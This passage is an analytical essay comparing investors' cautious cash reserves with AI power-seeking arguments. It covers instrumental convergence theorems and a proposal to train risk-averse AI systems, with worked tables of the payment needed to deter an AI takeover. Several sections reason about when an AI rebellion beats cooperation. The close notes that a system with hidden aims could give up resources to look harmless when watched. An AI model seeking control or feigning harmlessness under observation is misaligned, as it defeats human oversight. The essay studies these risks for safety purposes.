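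Questions about boxes also don't show which model a person doubts. Among Americans who rated their knowledge of the stock market as very low, people whose ambiguity aversion was one standard deviation higher were 4.6 percentage points less likely to own stocks. Among the rest, the difference was 1.2 points and not significant. This fits the idea that ambiguity aversion matters more when people are unfamiliar with the market, but the gap between the two groups was too imprecise to rule out chance.

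The move towards familiar assets is thus better established than the move towards safe ones. The latter appears in the American survey but not in the French records. A household with little in stocks and a large bank balance may fear that its model is wrong, but it may equally dislike known risk, expect low returns from stocks or need the money soon.

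## What power-seeking arguments predict about resources

According to the power-seeking argument, any agent has a reason to gather money, whatever it fears or wants, because money helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published an early version in 2008. A later one, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot would try to get computing power to choose its moves and money to buy chess books and tutors. It would want both early, to use them for longer and to keep rivals from using them first. If nothing held it back, it might even break into computers or rob banks to get them.

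Omohundro's reasoning is conditional. According to *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016), an agent that wants to play good chess should try to get more resources if they would help it play better.

### The steps of the argument

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this reasoning with a distinction between final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it values as means to something else. Applied to resources, and extended to the danger that worries many AI researchers, the argument has four steps:

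1. A highly capable agent could have almost any final goal.
2. Money, energy and computing power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
3. Capable agents will recognize this, so many of them will try to gain these resources.
4. Some will go so far that, if they succeed, people will permanently lose control of their future.

Bostrom treats the third step as following from the second. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a resource can be useful to an agent that would not pursue it by any means necessary. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if sure of escaping. An agent that does pursue resources may also stop far short of taking control from everyone else.

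### Gathering resources from places the agent does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) worked out when an agent takes resources that it does not value in themselves. In their model, the world is divided into regions. The agent can move resources between regions, and it judges a plan only by each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects how it values the outcome.

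"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces more. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually collect more energy than it took to make them.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region that offers a "cheap lunch", meaning a plan that yields more resources than it uses, and the plan does not tie up resources the agent needs elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region. If the extra resources also allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every best plan takes some. An agent that cares a little about the region still takes resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose from changes in the region.

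One illustration is the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to switch a bit. It wants as many bits as possible set to 1, but gives some regions more weight than others.

Suppose the agent's favourite region has four zeros, each worth one point once switched to 1, and a neighbouring region has four ones. If the agent leaves the neighbour alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to switch the other two, and scores two points at home. If it burns the neighbour's four bits, it can switch all four of its own. The next table shows its total score for different weights on the neighbour's bits.

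| Weight on each of the neighbour's bits | Score if it leaves them alone | Score if it burns all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 4 |

The neighbour is safe only if the agent gives the neighbour's bits a weight above one half. Even then, the agent protects the ones because it likes ones. If the neighbour's inhabitants preferred a mixture of zeros and ones, the agent would still switch or burn nearly all of the zeros.

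The agent in this model gathers energy to use it, not to hold a reserve for its own sake, because energy left unspent at the end adds nothing to its score.

### Why most goals favour having more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied control over the future instead of resources. They define an agent's power in a given position as the average value it could obtain from there across many possible goals. A goal assigns a reward R to each position the agent might occupy. For each goal, let V* be the largest total reward the agent could collect from its present position onwards, with a discount factor of β per step. Then

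power = (1 − β)/β × average over goals of (V* − R).

Subtracting R leaves out the reward for the current position, which the agent can no longer change. Multiplying by (1 − β)/β converts the discounted total into a reward per step. If β is 0.9 and the agent can get a reward of 1 at every step, V* is 10, V* − R is 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1.

For example, suppose an agent must choose between a voucher for a train ticket and some cash. The cash will buy either a coat or a bicycle, but not the ticket. The agent values the three items at 1, 2 and 3, in some order, and cares only about which one it ends up with, so there are six possible goals.

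| Value of ticket | Value of coat | Value of bicycle | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Voucher |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Voucher |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Cash |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Cash |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Cash |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Cash |

The cash is better than the voucher for four of the six goals. Averaged over all six, the agent can obtain a value of 2 with the voucher and 2.67 with the cash, so the cash gives it more power. If each item's value were instead a random number between 0 and 1, the averages would be one half with the voucher and two thirds with the cash.

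Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an agent can take one of two branches, and the larger branch contains a copy of everything in the smaller one, made up of different positions. If any goal's rewards are rearranged among the positions in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. An agent that has been shut down is stuck in a single position, so most goals favour avoiding shutdown if the agent cares about its long-run average reward.

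Extra options can strengthen the tendency. In a toy example from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, they raise the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown from at least half to at least three quarters. By similar counting, if the cash could buy any one of nine items, none of them the ticket, the cash would be better than the voucher for nine goals in ten.

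However, an option that gives more power does not always attract more agents. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to three final positions and a second leads to only two of the same three. The first route gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but only a third of goals favour it, because it is a detour for the rest. Similarly, someone who already knows they want a bicycle, and can buy one today, gains nothing by holding cash that could also buy a coat.

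These theorems concern options, not resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that give nearly equal weight to the present and the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

### Predictions for a safe, liquid asset

Money in a bank account is useful for many goals because its owner can exchange it for many other things. The power-seeking argument therefore predicts a demand for liquid assets, at least among agents that have not decided what to buy or cannot buy it yet.

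The power-seeking argument gives much less reason to want assets that are safe in value. In the Bit Universe, each extra unit of energy is worth the same to the agent as long as plenty of zeros remain to be switched. The agent would therefore stake all its energy on a coin toss that would either triple that energy or destroy it, because the average result is one and a half times the starting amount. An agent would prefer safe resources only if its goal made it risk averse, and the argument is not limited to such goals.

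There may be no limit to the resources an agent wants, even when its goal is limited. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Even after making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly and that every paperclip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to keep checking and correcting its work.

Suppose the agent finishes its task with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If using resources on checks has no downside for the agent, it never has a reason to stop. If the resources for each check matter as much to it as 0.05 percentage points of success probability, it stops after two. The limit on checking therefore comes from the downside of using resources,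 even though the goal is small.

Bostrom expects these costs to become very low for an agent with advanced technology and no rivals. A single self-copying spacecraft might gather resources from a large part of the universe for little more than the cost of the first launch. Discounting the future wouldn't stop the expansion, because the agent would discount the costs of later expeditions along with the benefits.

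Bostrom accepts that an agent may decide that more resources aren't worth what it must give up to get them if it lacks the technology to gather or use resources easily, or if it competes with others as capable as itself. An investor in an ordinary market is in this position, since having more money later means spending less now or taking more risk.

Power-seeking arguments do not require the agent to be uncertain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares' agent knows exactly what each action will do and still gathers resources. Turner and colleagues allow random events, but their agent knows the probabilities and its own goal. Their definition of power averages over goals, which can represent an outsider's uncertainty about what the agent wants rather than the agent's own. A robust investor, by contrast, holds a larger reserve because they doubt their model.

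Uncertainty can increase the amount of resources an agent wants, as in the example of an agent that repeatedly checks its paperclip count. Bostrom also suggests that an agent could use spare resources for backup systems and defences. These precautions are only some of the many possible uses for resources, and the power-seeking argument does not depend on them.

### Whether other people lose

Some critics of Omohundro and Bostrom have suggested that capable agents would choose to cooperate, since an agent that trades for what it wants can also benefit the people it deals with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent that cares only about its own goal will trade only while trade brings in more than it could get by force or other means. An agent that has good reason to trade with partners about as powerful as itself may lose that reason if it becomes much more powerful than they are.

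Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt the suggestion that a powerful agent would leave people alone because resources are so abundant in space. They point out that access to one source is not a reason to ignore another. The agent would leave people alone only if it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources, which they think is unlikely because each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

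Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a case in which nobody loses when someone else has power. A group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each can get whatever pizza they like. Conflict arises when people want different things and will not give way, because one person can then get their choice only if the others can't prevent it.

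Gaining money can leave others with less, but it doesn't have to. A saver who lends to a firm that builds a factory can become richer while others do too, whereas an agent that seizes a fixed stock of energy leaves less for everyone else. Money also keeps its purchasing power only while other people produce goods and accept it as payment, so an agent that stores its wealth as money has some reason to keep an economy running.

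### Slight biases or near-certainties?

The voucher example shows a weakness in the argument, since cash was the worse choice for a third of the goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow used decision theory to study what can be predicted about an agent with random desires, and found biases towards keeping its present desires, keeping options open and making choices that leave less to chance.

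An agent with random values can be biased towards leaving less to chance, even if it doesn't dislike risk. Suppose it can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between outcomes C and D, and its value for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of C and D, which is less likely to be extreme than a single random number. The coin toss is therefore the best choice only 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time. The agent isn't choosing how to store wealth, so we can infer little from this bias about whether it would hold a safe reserve.

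Gallow does not find that power-seeking is convergent in this sense. Thorstad also reports Gallow's point that taking power away from people might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A bias towards keeping options open therefore does not necessarily lead to a bias towards acquiring as many resources as possible.

Tarsney defends a stronger claim about resources that help with every goal. If more money, energy or computing power would let an agent improve its chances whatever its goal, then any agent that maximizes expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others will choose to have more, and will accept some small loss or risk to get it. This makes the choice nearly certain instead of slightly more likely, but the condition is demanding because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney accepts that agents will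 rarely, if ever, face options that meet it exactly.

A general preference for power may not settle the choice between options that involve such trade-offs. In an example based on Tarsney's proof, there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50%, leaving the others at one in six each. The next table shows the agent's highest chance of a good outcome.

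| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good and one is bad | 100% | 83% |
| One outcome is good and three are bad | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a position that works like insurance, while one that is hard to please prefers a position that works like a bet on a prize. Tarsney proves that, without more information about what agents want, no ranking of every position by power can reliably predict which one they are more likely to choose. Predicting demand for reserves requires the same information, because whether an agent would rather hold safe assets or gamble for a larger fortune depends on its goal.

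The gap matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is close to the best position for nearly every goal, so most agents would want it unless getting it meant giving up a great deal or they already expected a very good outcome. In a world of many competitors, where even the strongest can't hope for such power, Tarsney thinks the argument may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

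### From useful resources to catastrophe

Thorstad's main objection is that the argument supports fears of catastrophe only if it shows that agents will pursue power even when doing so causes enormous harm to people. The usual informal case for this is that designers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. Thorstad accepts that some errors are likely but replies that a small error isn't enough. For example, an agent that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea has a flawed goal but no reason to take over the world.

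Thorstad adds that language models already understand moral reasons well. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research. This is evidence that the model could recognize the moral problem, but weaker evidence of how a more capable agent would act while pursuing a goal on its own.

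Thorstad also doubts that counting goals reveals much about real agents. If designers replaced the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that an agent could never leave, Turner and colleagues' theorem would imply that most goals favour entering it. Designers could then avoid the danger by offering agents such a network. But if a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would choose.

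The cash and voucher example has the same weakness. If the voucher let its holder choose among five nearly identical seats, and each seat counted as a separate outcome, the voucher would be the better choice under most rearranged goals. But a traveller who cares only about reaching the destination would value it no more than a voucher without a choice of seats.

Designers don't pick goals at random either. Thorstad compares them to a person choosing between helping an elderly woman across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values the person places on the two outcomes would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good goals, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent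 agent would be alarming, so the argument doesn't need to show that it is certain.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to Benson-Tilsen and Soares on similar grounds. An agent indifferent to people would unsurprisingly take their resources, but designers could make it give people a high weight. They could also make it risk-averse or cap its utility, so that extra resources elsewhere would be a poor reason to harm anyone. A cap may not be enough by itself, though, because the agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips already has capped utility and still keeps gathering resources as long as doing so has no downside for it.

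## Hedge or stockpile: five tests

A robust investor's reserve can be described as a hedge or a stockpile. A hedge protects a plan against one particular mistake, and the investor would not want it if that mistake were impossible. Maenhout describes his investor this way: the investor "insures against some endogenous worst case", meaning a worst case that depends on the investor's own portfolio. A stockpile is a reserve the investor wants because money helps with almost any goal, as the power-seeking argument predicts.

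Five tests help distinguish a hedge from a stockpile: whether the investor expects to grow richer, whether the reserve has a ceiling, whether almost any goal would lead the investor to build it, whether it leaves other people worse off, and whether caution would deter the investor from a risky bid for control.

### Does the investor expect to own more later?

Someone who stockpiles gives up spending now in order to own more later. The baseline investor with γ = 3 and θ = 3 does cut spending, but also moves half of their wealth out of the asset with the higher expected return. Under the reference model, wealth is expected to grow at

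r + risky share × (μ − r) − spending rate.

An investor who trusts the estimates earns 0.72% plus 96.5% of 7.39%, or 7.85% a year, and spends 3.52%, so wealth grows by 4.33%. The doubting investor earns 4.28% and spends 1.74% under the fixed-budget rule that Balter and colleagues derive, so wealth grows by 2.54%. Doubt lowers the expected return by 3.56 points, and lower spending offsets half of that loss.

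| Robustness parameter θ | Expected return on the portfolio | Spending rate | Expected growth of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.85% | 3.52% | 4.33% |
| 1 | 6.07% | 2.48% | 3.58% |
| 3 | 4.28% | 1.74% | 2.54% |
| 6 | 3.10% | 1.41% | 1.69% |
| 12 | 2.15% | 1.24% | 0.90% |
| No limit | 0.72% | 1.15% | −0.43% |

An investor with unlimited doubt holds no stocks and slowly uses up their wealth, even though they spend a smaller fraction of it than any other investor in the table.

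In this market, more doubt always lowers expected growth, whatever the investor's preferences and whether it raises or lowers saving. Let x be γ/(γ + θ), the fraction of the excess return that remains in the worst-case model. More doubt makes x smaller. Expected growth rises with x at a rate proportional to 1 − (1 − ψ)x, which is always positive because x is at most 1 and ψ is above zero.

In exchange, the investor does better if the estimate is wrong. The next table shows median wealth after 30 years for investors who start with $100,000.

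| Investor | Reference model is right | Worst-case model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimates | $256,000 | $88,000 |
| Doubts them, θ = 3 | $196,000 | $115,000 |

Part of the gap in the last column is money the trusting investor has already spent. But if the reference model is right, the trusting investor ends up richer despite spending twice the share of wealth every year. The other investor gives up growth in the likely case for protection in the unfavourable one, as people do when they buy insurance.

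The stockpile reading has more support if we count only safe wealth. The doubting investor starts with $51,800 in the safe asset and the trusting investor with $3,500. The trusting investor's safe holdings grow faster, because they are a constant share of faster-growing wealth, but on average they would take about 150 years to catch up.

Doubt about wages affects wealth growth differently. A household that doubts its income forecast saves in an asset it trusts without giving up any return, so its wealth is expected to grow. But it doesn't plan to become rich, because in its worst-case model falling income uses up everything it saves.

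An economy made up entirely of such households may be unable to accumulate anything. In *Ambiguity, Low Risk-Free Rates, and Consumption Inequality*, Luo, Nie and Young (2019) studied doubt about the model in a Huggett (1993) economy, where households lend only to one another. Average savings stay at zero, so the stronger wish to save lowers the interest rate instead.

### Does the reserve have a ceiling?

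A household that needs $10,000 for a new roof has no reason to keep $20,000 for it. In Maenhout's model, the reserve has no such limit because it grows in proportion to wealth. With θ = 3, the reserve is 51.8% of wealth, which is $51,800 for an investor with $100,000 and $518 million for one with $1 billion.

Doubt doesn't cause this apparent stockpiling. Merton's investor, who has no doubts, also holds a constant share of wealth in the safe asset, and Maenhout scaled the entropy penalty to keep the share constant. The reserve also stays in proportion to the spending it protects.

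If the penalty is constant and γ is above 1, fear of a wrong model fades as wealth grows. The next table shows how much doubt adds to the baseline investor's safe holdings under each version of the penalty. Both versions have θ = 3 at wealth of $100,000, and the last column ignores how the constant penalty changes the value of wealth.

| Wealth | Added reserve, Maenhout's scaling | Added reserve, constant penalty |
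|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $24,100 | $38,600 |
| $100,000 | $48,200 | $48,200 |
| $200,000 | $96,500 | $38,600 |
| $400,000 | $192,900 | $22,700 |

With a constant penalty, the added reserve peaks at about $48,000 and then shrinks. A modelling choice that Maenhout made partly for convenience therefore determines whether a reserve caused by doubt has a ceiling. Economists have little evidence about which version of the model describes real investors.

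A ceiling on the reserve also doesn't limit the investor's wish for wealth. In both versions the investor would always rather have another dollar, as would the trusting investor. Nearly all economic models include this preference, so it isn't evidence that fear of a wrong model makes people stockpile.

### Would almost any goal lead to the same reserve?

The power-seeking argument is meant to hold for agents with very different goals. These models represent an investor's goals with γ and ψ, and the effect of doubt depends on both and on which estimate the investor doubts. In the table below, θ is 3 in the first, second and last rows and 0.8 in the third. A negative safe share means the investor has borrowed. The fourth investor fully trusts the estimates for stocks but thinks the safe rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1%.

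| Investor | Safe share without and with doubt | Spending rate without and with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts stocks; γ = 3, ψ = 1/3 | 3.5%, then 51.8% | 3.52%, then 1.74% |
| Doubts stocks; γ = 3, ψ = 1.5 | 3.5%, then 51.8% | 0.86%, then 2.19% |
| Doubts stocks; γ = 0.8, ψ = 1.25 | −262%, then −81% | 0.23%, then 2.73% |
| Doubts the safe rate; γ = 3, ψ = 1/3 | 3.5%, then 0% | 3.52% in both cases |
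| Doubts that stocks will do badly; γ = 3, ψ = 1/3 | 126%, then 113% | 1.32%, then 1.19% |

The investor in the last row estimates that stocks will return two percentage points a year less than the safe asset. They sell stocks short (borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less) and keep the proceeds in the safe asset. They fear that stocks will do better than expected. Biagini and Pınar prove that doubt shrinks short positions as well as long ones, so this investor buys back some of the shares, which reduces their safe holdings.

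The safe share rises in three rows and falls in two. In every row, doubt makes the investor bet less on the number they are unsure of. An investor who owns stocks and doubts their expected return will therefore hold more of the safe asset or owe less. This fits the hedge reading better, because a hedge depends on what the investor fears, whereas a stockpile of general-purpose resources should be useful whatever the fear.

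This pattern has exceptions. Vardas and Xepapadeas found that total risky holdings can rise when an investor has two risky assets to choose from. The investor in Gollier's model puts more into the doubtful asset to reach a fixed sum.

The strongest version of the power-seeking argument doesn't apply to this choice, because it is about how much wealth an agent has, and doubt mainly changes the form in which the investor holds that wealth. Tarsney's theorem covers only positions from which an agent can do better whatever its goal. Having $200,000 instead of $100,000 is roughly such a position. Holding half of $100,000 in stocks, instead of almost all of it, is not such a position because it improves the bad outcomes but worsens the good ones.

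The stockpile reading still has some merit here. Many economists think that most people have a γ above 1, and most people who invest own stocks instead of selling them short. For them, doubt about stocks leads to a larger safe reserve, whether they are saving for a house, a pension or their children. The tendency is widespread among human investors because they have similar preferences and circumstances, which an agent with arbitrary goals need not share.

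### Does the reserve come at other people's expense?

Maenhout's investor trades voluntarily at prices they can't affect. The imagined opponent exists only "in the mind of the decision-maker", as Balter and colleagues put it, so the investor can't bribe, deceive or disarm it, and can only respond by holding fewer stocks.

This is an assumption about the market, and it rules out much of the danger described in power-seeking arguments. Real investors can sometimes influence whatever makes their estimates uncertain. They can buy enough shares to control a company, lobby for rules that protect its profits, or drive out a competitor.

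The model does imply how much such actions would be worth. A guarantee that stocks will earn an average excess return of 7.39%, with the same yearly ups and downs, would raise the risk-adjusted return the baseline investor plans for from 1.61% to 4.28%. Under the fixed-budget rule, an investor with $100,000 would pay up to about $2,670 a year for this guarantee, more than the $1,740 they spend on themselves.

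An insurance company could sell such a guarantee. But an investor who could make the return equally certain by gaining control of the companies would be willing to pay the same amount for control. Fear of a wrong model can therefore motivate an investor to seek power when power would remove that fear. The robust investor seems harmless on this test because the model doesn't include the option of gaining control.

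People can also harm others without taking anything from them. In Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model of a financial crisis, traders keep only their own cash, yet their hoarding leaves the group worse off. The traders don't benefit from this and would accept a credible arrangement that prevented it, while an agent that gains by taking resources from others has no reason to accept such an arrangement.

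### Does caution deter a bid for control?

Trying to seize control of the world would be a gamble for an AI system, since people might shut it down if it failed. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill therefore suggest that AI companies train their systems to be risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources, so that even a system with the wrong goals would prefer a reliable wage to a risky rebellion.

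Such a system would, for example, choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Thornley and MacAskill recommend a utility function that can be written as

utility = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future pay. Each additional $100 closes about 63% of the remaining distance to the maximum utility of 1. Someone with $400 is already at 0.98, so the rest of the universe could add only 0.02.

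Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it almost unlimited resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. A promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If it valued each extra dollar equally, however rich it already was, people would have to promise it 98% of the universe.

In general, the payment must be larger than

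100 × ln(p / (p − q)),

where p is the chance of being paid and q is the chance that the rebellion succeeds. The next table applies this formula, rounding up to the next dollar.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of being paid | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 60% | $180 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
| 99% | 95% | No payment is enough |

If the system discounts future pay at 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. The exact degree of risk aversion matters less than one might expect, because even a system ten thousand times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers affordable for a very capable worker.

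This kind of caution leads to an even larger safe reserve than the robust investor's. Over a one-year horizon, an investor with this utility function would put about $289 into the baseline stock and keep the rest safe, whether they had $1,000 or a billion dollars. Thornley and MacAskill count this as an advantage because a system that avoids risky investments will struggle to get rich enough to take over gradually, and one that does become rich is no more willing to gamble than before. A large safe reserve can therefore be a sign that an agent is unlikely to seek control.

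### Where the deterrent fails

Risk aversion deters gambles, but a rebellion that is almost certain to succeed carries little risk. In the last row of the table, rebellion is the safer choice, and no payment can change that. Forethought accepts this and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could then help people give later systems the right goals.

The same problem arises on a small scale. Suppose a system can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With the recommended utility function it cooperates, but a system ten times as risk-averse would steal. Both systems still pursue resources, but their risk aversion affects how they do so. Thornley and MacAskill present risk aversion as a way of shaping the drive to acquire resources because they think removing that drive may be very difficult.

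A cautious system might also want control to prevent disasters. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, a system wants more blue paperclips and fewer red ones, and faces a 20% chance of a disaster that creates 2,000 red paperclips. Rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding, which would prevent the disaster. Cooperation wouldn't prevent it, but would give the system a 51% chance of being paid enough to make 394 blue paperclips, which would offset part of the damage.

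If the system rebels, it has a 10% chance of suffering the full disaster. If it cooperates, it has a 9.8% chance of the full disaster and a 10.2% chance of the partly offset one. With this utility function, the partly offset disaster is only about 2% as bad as the full one, so cooperating carries the same expected harm as a 9.998% chance of the full disaster. That makes cooperating slightly better than rebelling, and a higher chance of being paid would widen the margin.

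The result holds only if a modest payment can soften the disaster. Critics point out that it may not in a conflict where the winner takes everything. Money is then worth little to the system until it has nearly enough to win, and at that point each additional dollar is worth more than the last. Thornley replies that even a fairly small chance that money would help is enough to restore the system's caution.

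Other critics worry that a cautious system may wait until it is strong enough to be sure of winning, while a bolder one might try too early, fail, and give people clear evidence of the danger. The reply is that people would have to let the bolder system have a real chance of success, and that a cautious system could reveal its aims more safely if they paid it to. Which approach is better depends on how convincing that paid disclosure would be.

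The most basic doubt is whether the training would work. Developers can train a system on gambles over small sums, but they can't safely test it with a real opportunity to take over the world. Forethought reports that in early experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but not perfectly to enormous ones. Those experiments used hypothetical choices, so they are weak evidence of how a system would act if it believed the opportunity was real.

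### Fear of a wrong model is a different kind of caution

The systems that Thornley and MacAskill describe are cautious because extra resources soon become almost worthless to them. They would turn down a gamble on control even if they knew the odds exactly. A robust agent is cautious because it doesn't trust its estimate of the odds, and that distrust alone is a much weaker deterrent.

Suppose a system values every unit of resources equally and thinks a rebellion that would win it the universe could have any chance of success from 10% to 90%. Using maxmin, it plans for 10%. This caution makes rebellion less attractive, but the system would still prefer it to any certain payment smaller than a tenth of the universe.

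The system may also fear that its model of the promised payment is wrong. The next table combines the recommended utility function with maxmin. The system's best estimates are a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and a 90% chance of being paid.

| What the system doubts | Lowest plausible chance of success | Lowest plausible chance of payment | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 90% | $82 |
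| The rebellion | 20% | 90% | $26 |
| The promise | 50% | 45% | No payment is enough |
| Both | 20% | 45% | $59 |

Doubts about rebellion make the system's cooperation cheaper to secure, but doubts about the promised payment can make cooperation impossible, even when the system's best estimate is that people will almost certainly pay. Whether greater caution favors cooperation therefore depends on which of the two options the system is more uncertain about.

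The robust investor moves into the safe asset because the model assumes the safe rate is known. An AI system has no such asset unless people provide one. A record of kept promises would help. If people had made 100 similar promises and kept them all, a standard 95% lower bound on the chance of their keeping the next one would be about 97%. Nobody has a record of attempts to take over the world, so a system that dislikes unknown odds would have good reason to prefer the wage.

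That record must be believable. Forethought notes that a system could distrust real offers because developers control almost everything it sees and people are likely to make it fake ones. Forethought recommends actually paying the systems, making public commitments, and keeping some communication channels free of false offers.

### What happens when the fear is gone

The two readings predict different behaviour once the investor has nothing left to fear. If the baseline investor receives the guarantee described earlier for free and believes it, safe holdings fall from $51,800 to $3,500 and annual spending rises from $1,740 to $3,520. Someone who holds the money because it might be useful for almost anything would have no reason to run the reserve down, because the guarantee doesn't make the money any less useful.

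An observer would have to look at the reserve, not total wealth. After the guarantee, the hedger's expected wealth grows by 4.33% a year instead of 2.54%, because a larger share of it is in stocks. An observer who looked only at total wealth would think that removing the fear had turned a cautious investor into an accumulator.

The price an investor will pay for the guarantee can separate fear of a wrong model from dislike of known risk, which the portfolio alone cannot do. The robust investor would pay up to 2.67% of wealth a year. An investor who trusts the estimate already expects 7.39% and would pay nothing, even with a risk aversion of 6 and the same portfolio as the robust investor. But the price can't separate fear from firm pessimism, because someone convinced that the excess return is 3.70% would pay as much as the robust investor.

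For the household that doubts its income forecast, the equivalent offer is a guaranteed income. Suppose that after ten years it has its expected savings of $67,000 and an income of $40,000, and someone guarantees that income for life. Its spending rises from $38,300 to about $43,300, and it stops adding to its savings. It spends the interest but not the savings themselves, because its patience matches the interest rate. A less patient household would run the savings down. When savings were built up against doubts about income, the fact that they stop growing is therefore a more reliable sign of a hedge than whether they shrink.

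Insurance against one specific need is a better test than a general guarantee. Suppose a household keeps $10,000 in the bank in case its roof fails, and an insurer offers a policy that would pay the roofer directly and cover nothing else. A household that saved only for the roof can buy the policy and use the $10,000 for something else. A household that values money for its many uses may also buy the policy if it is cheap, but it will still keep the $10,000.

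The traders in Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model behave like hedgers. The central bank's promise pays out only in one kind of emergency, yet it leads them to release some of their own cash.

An owner who keeps the reserve after such an offer isn't necessarily an accumulator. The owner may doubt that the insurer will pay, may be saving for a second need that nobody has noticed, or may be patient. The test is more informative when the reserve shrinks, because then at least part of it was a hedge.

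Even that conclusion is less secure if the agent knows it is being watched. Developers could guarantee an AI system extra computing power if a task goes wrong, then see whether it gives up its own reserve. A system with hidden aims might do so to look harmless. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying the system and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to safety checks. This test is harder to fake without a sacrifice, because a risk-averse system that spent the money on something it didn't want would lose most of what it could hope to gain.
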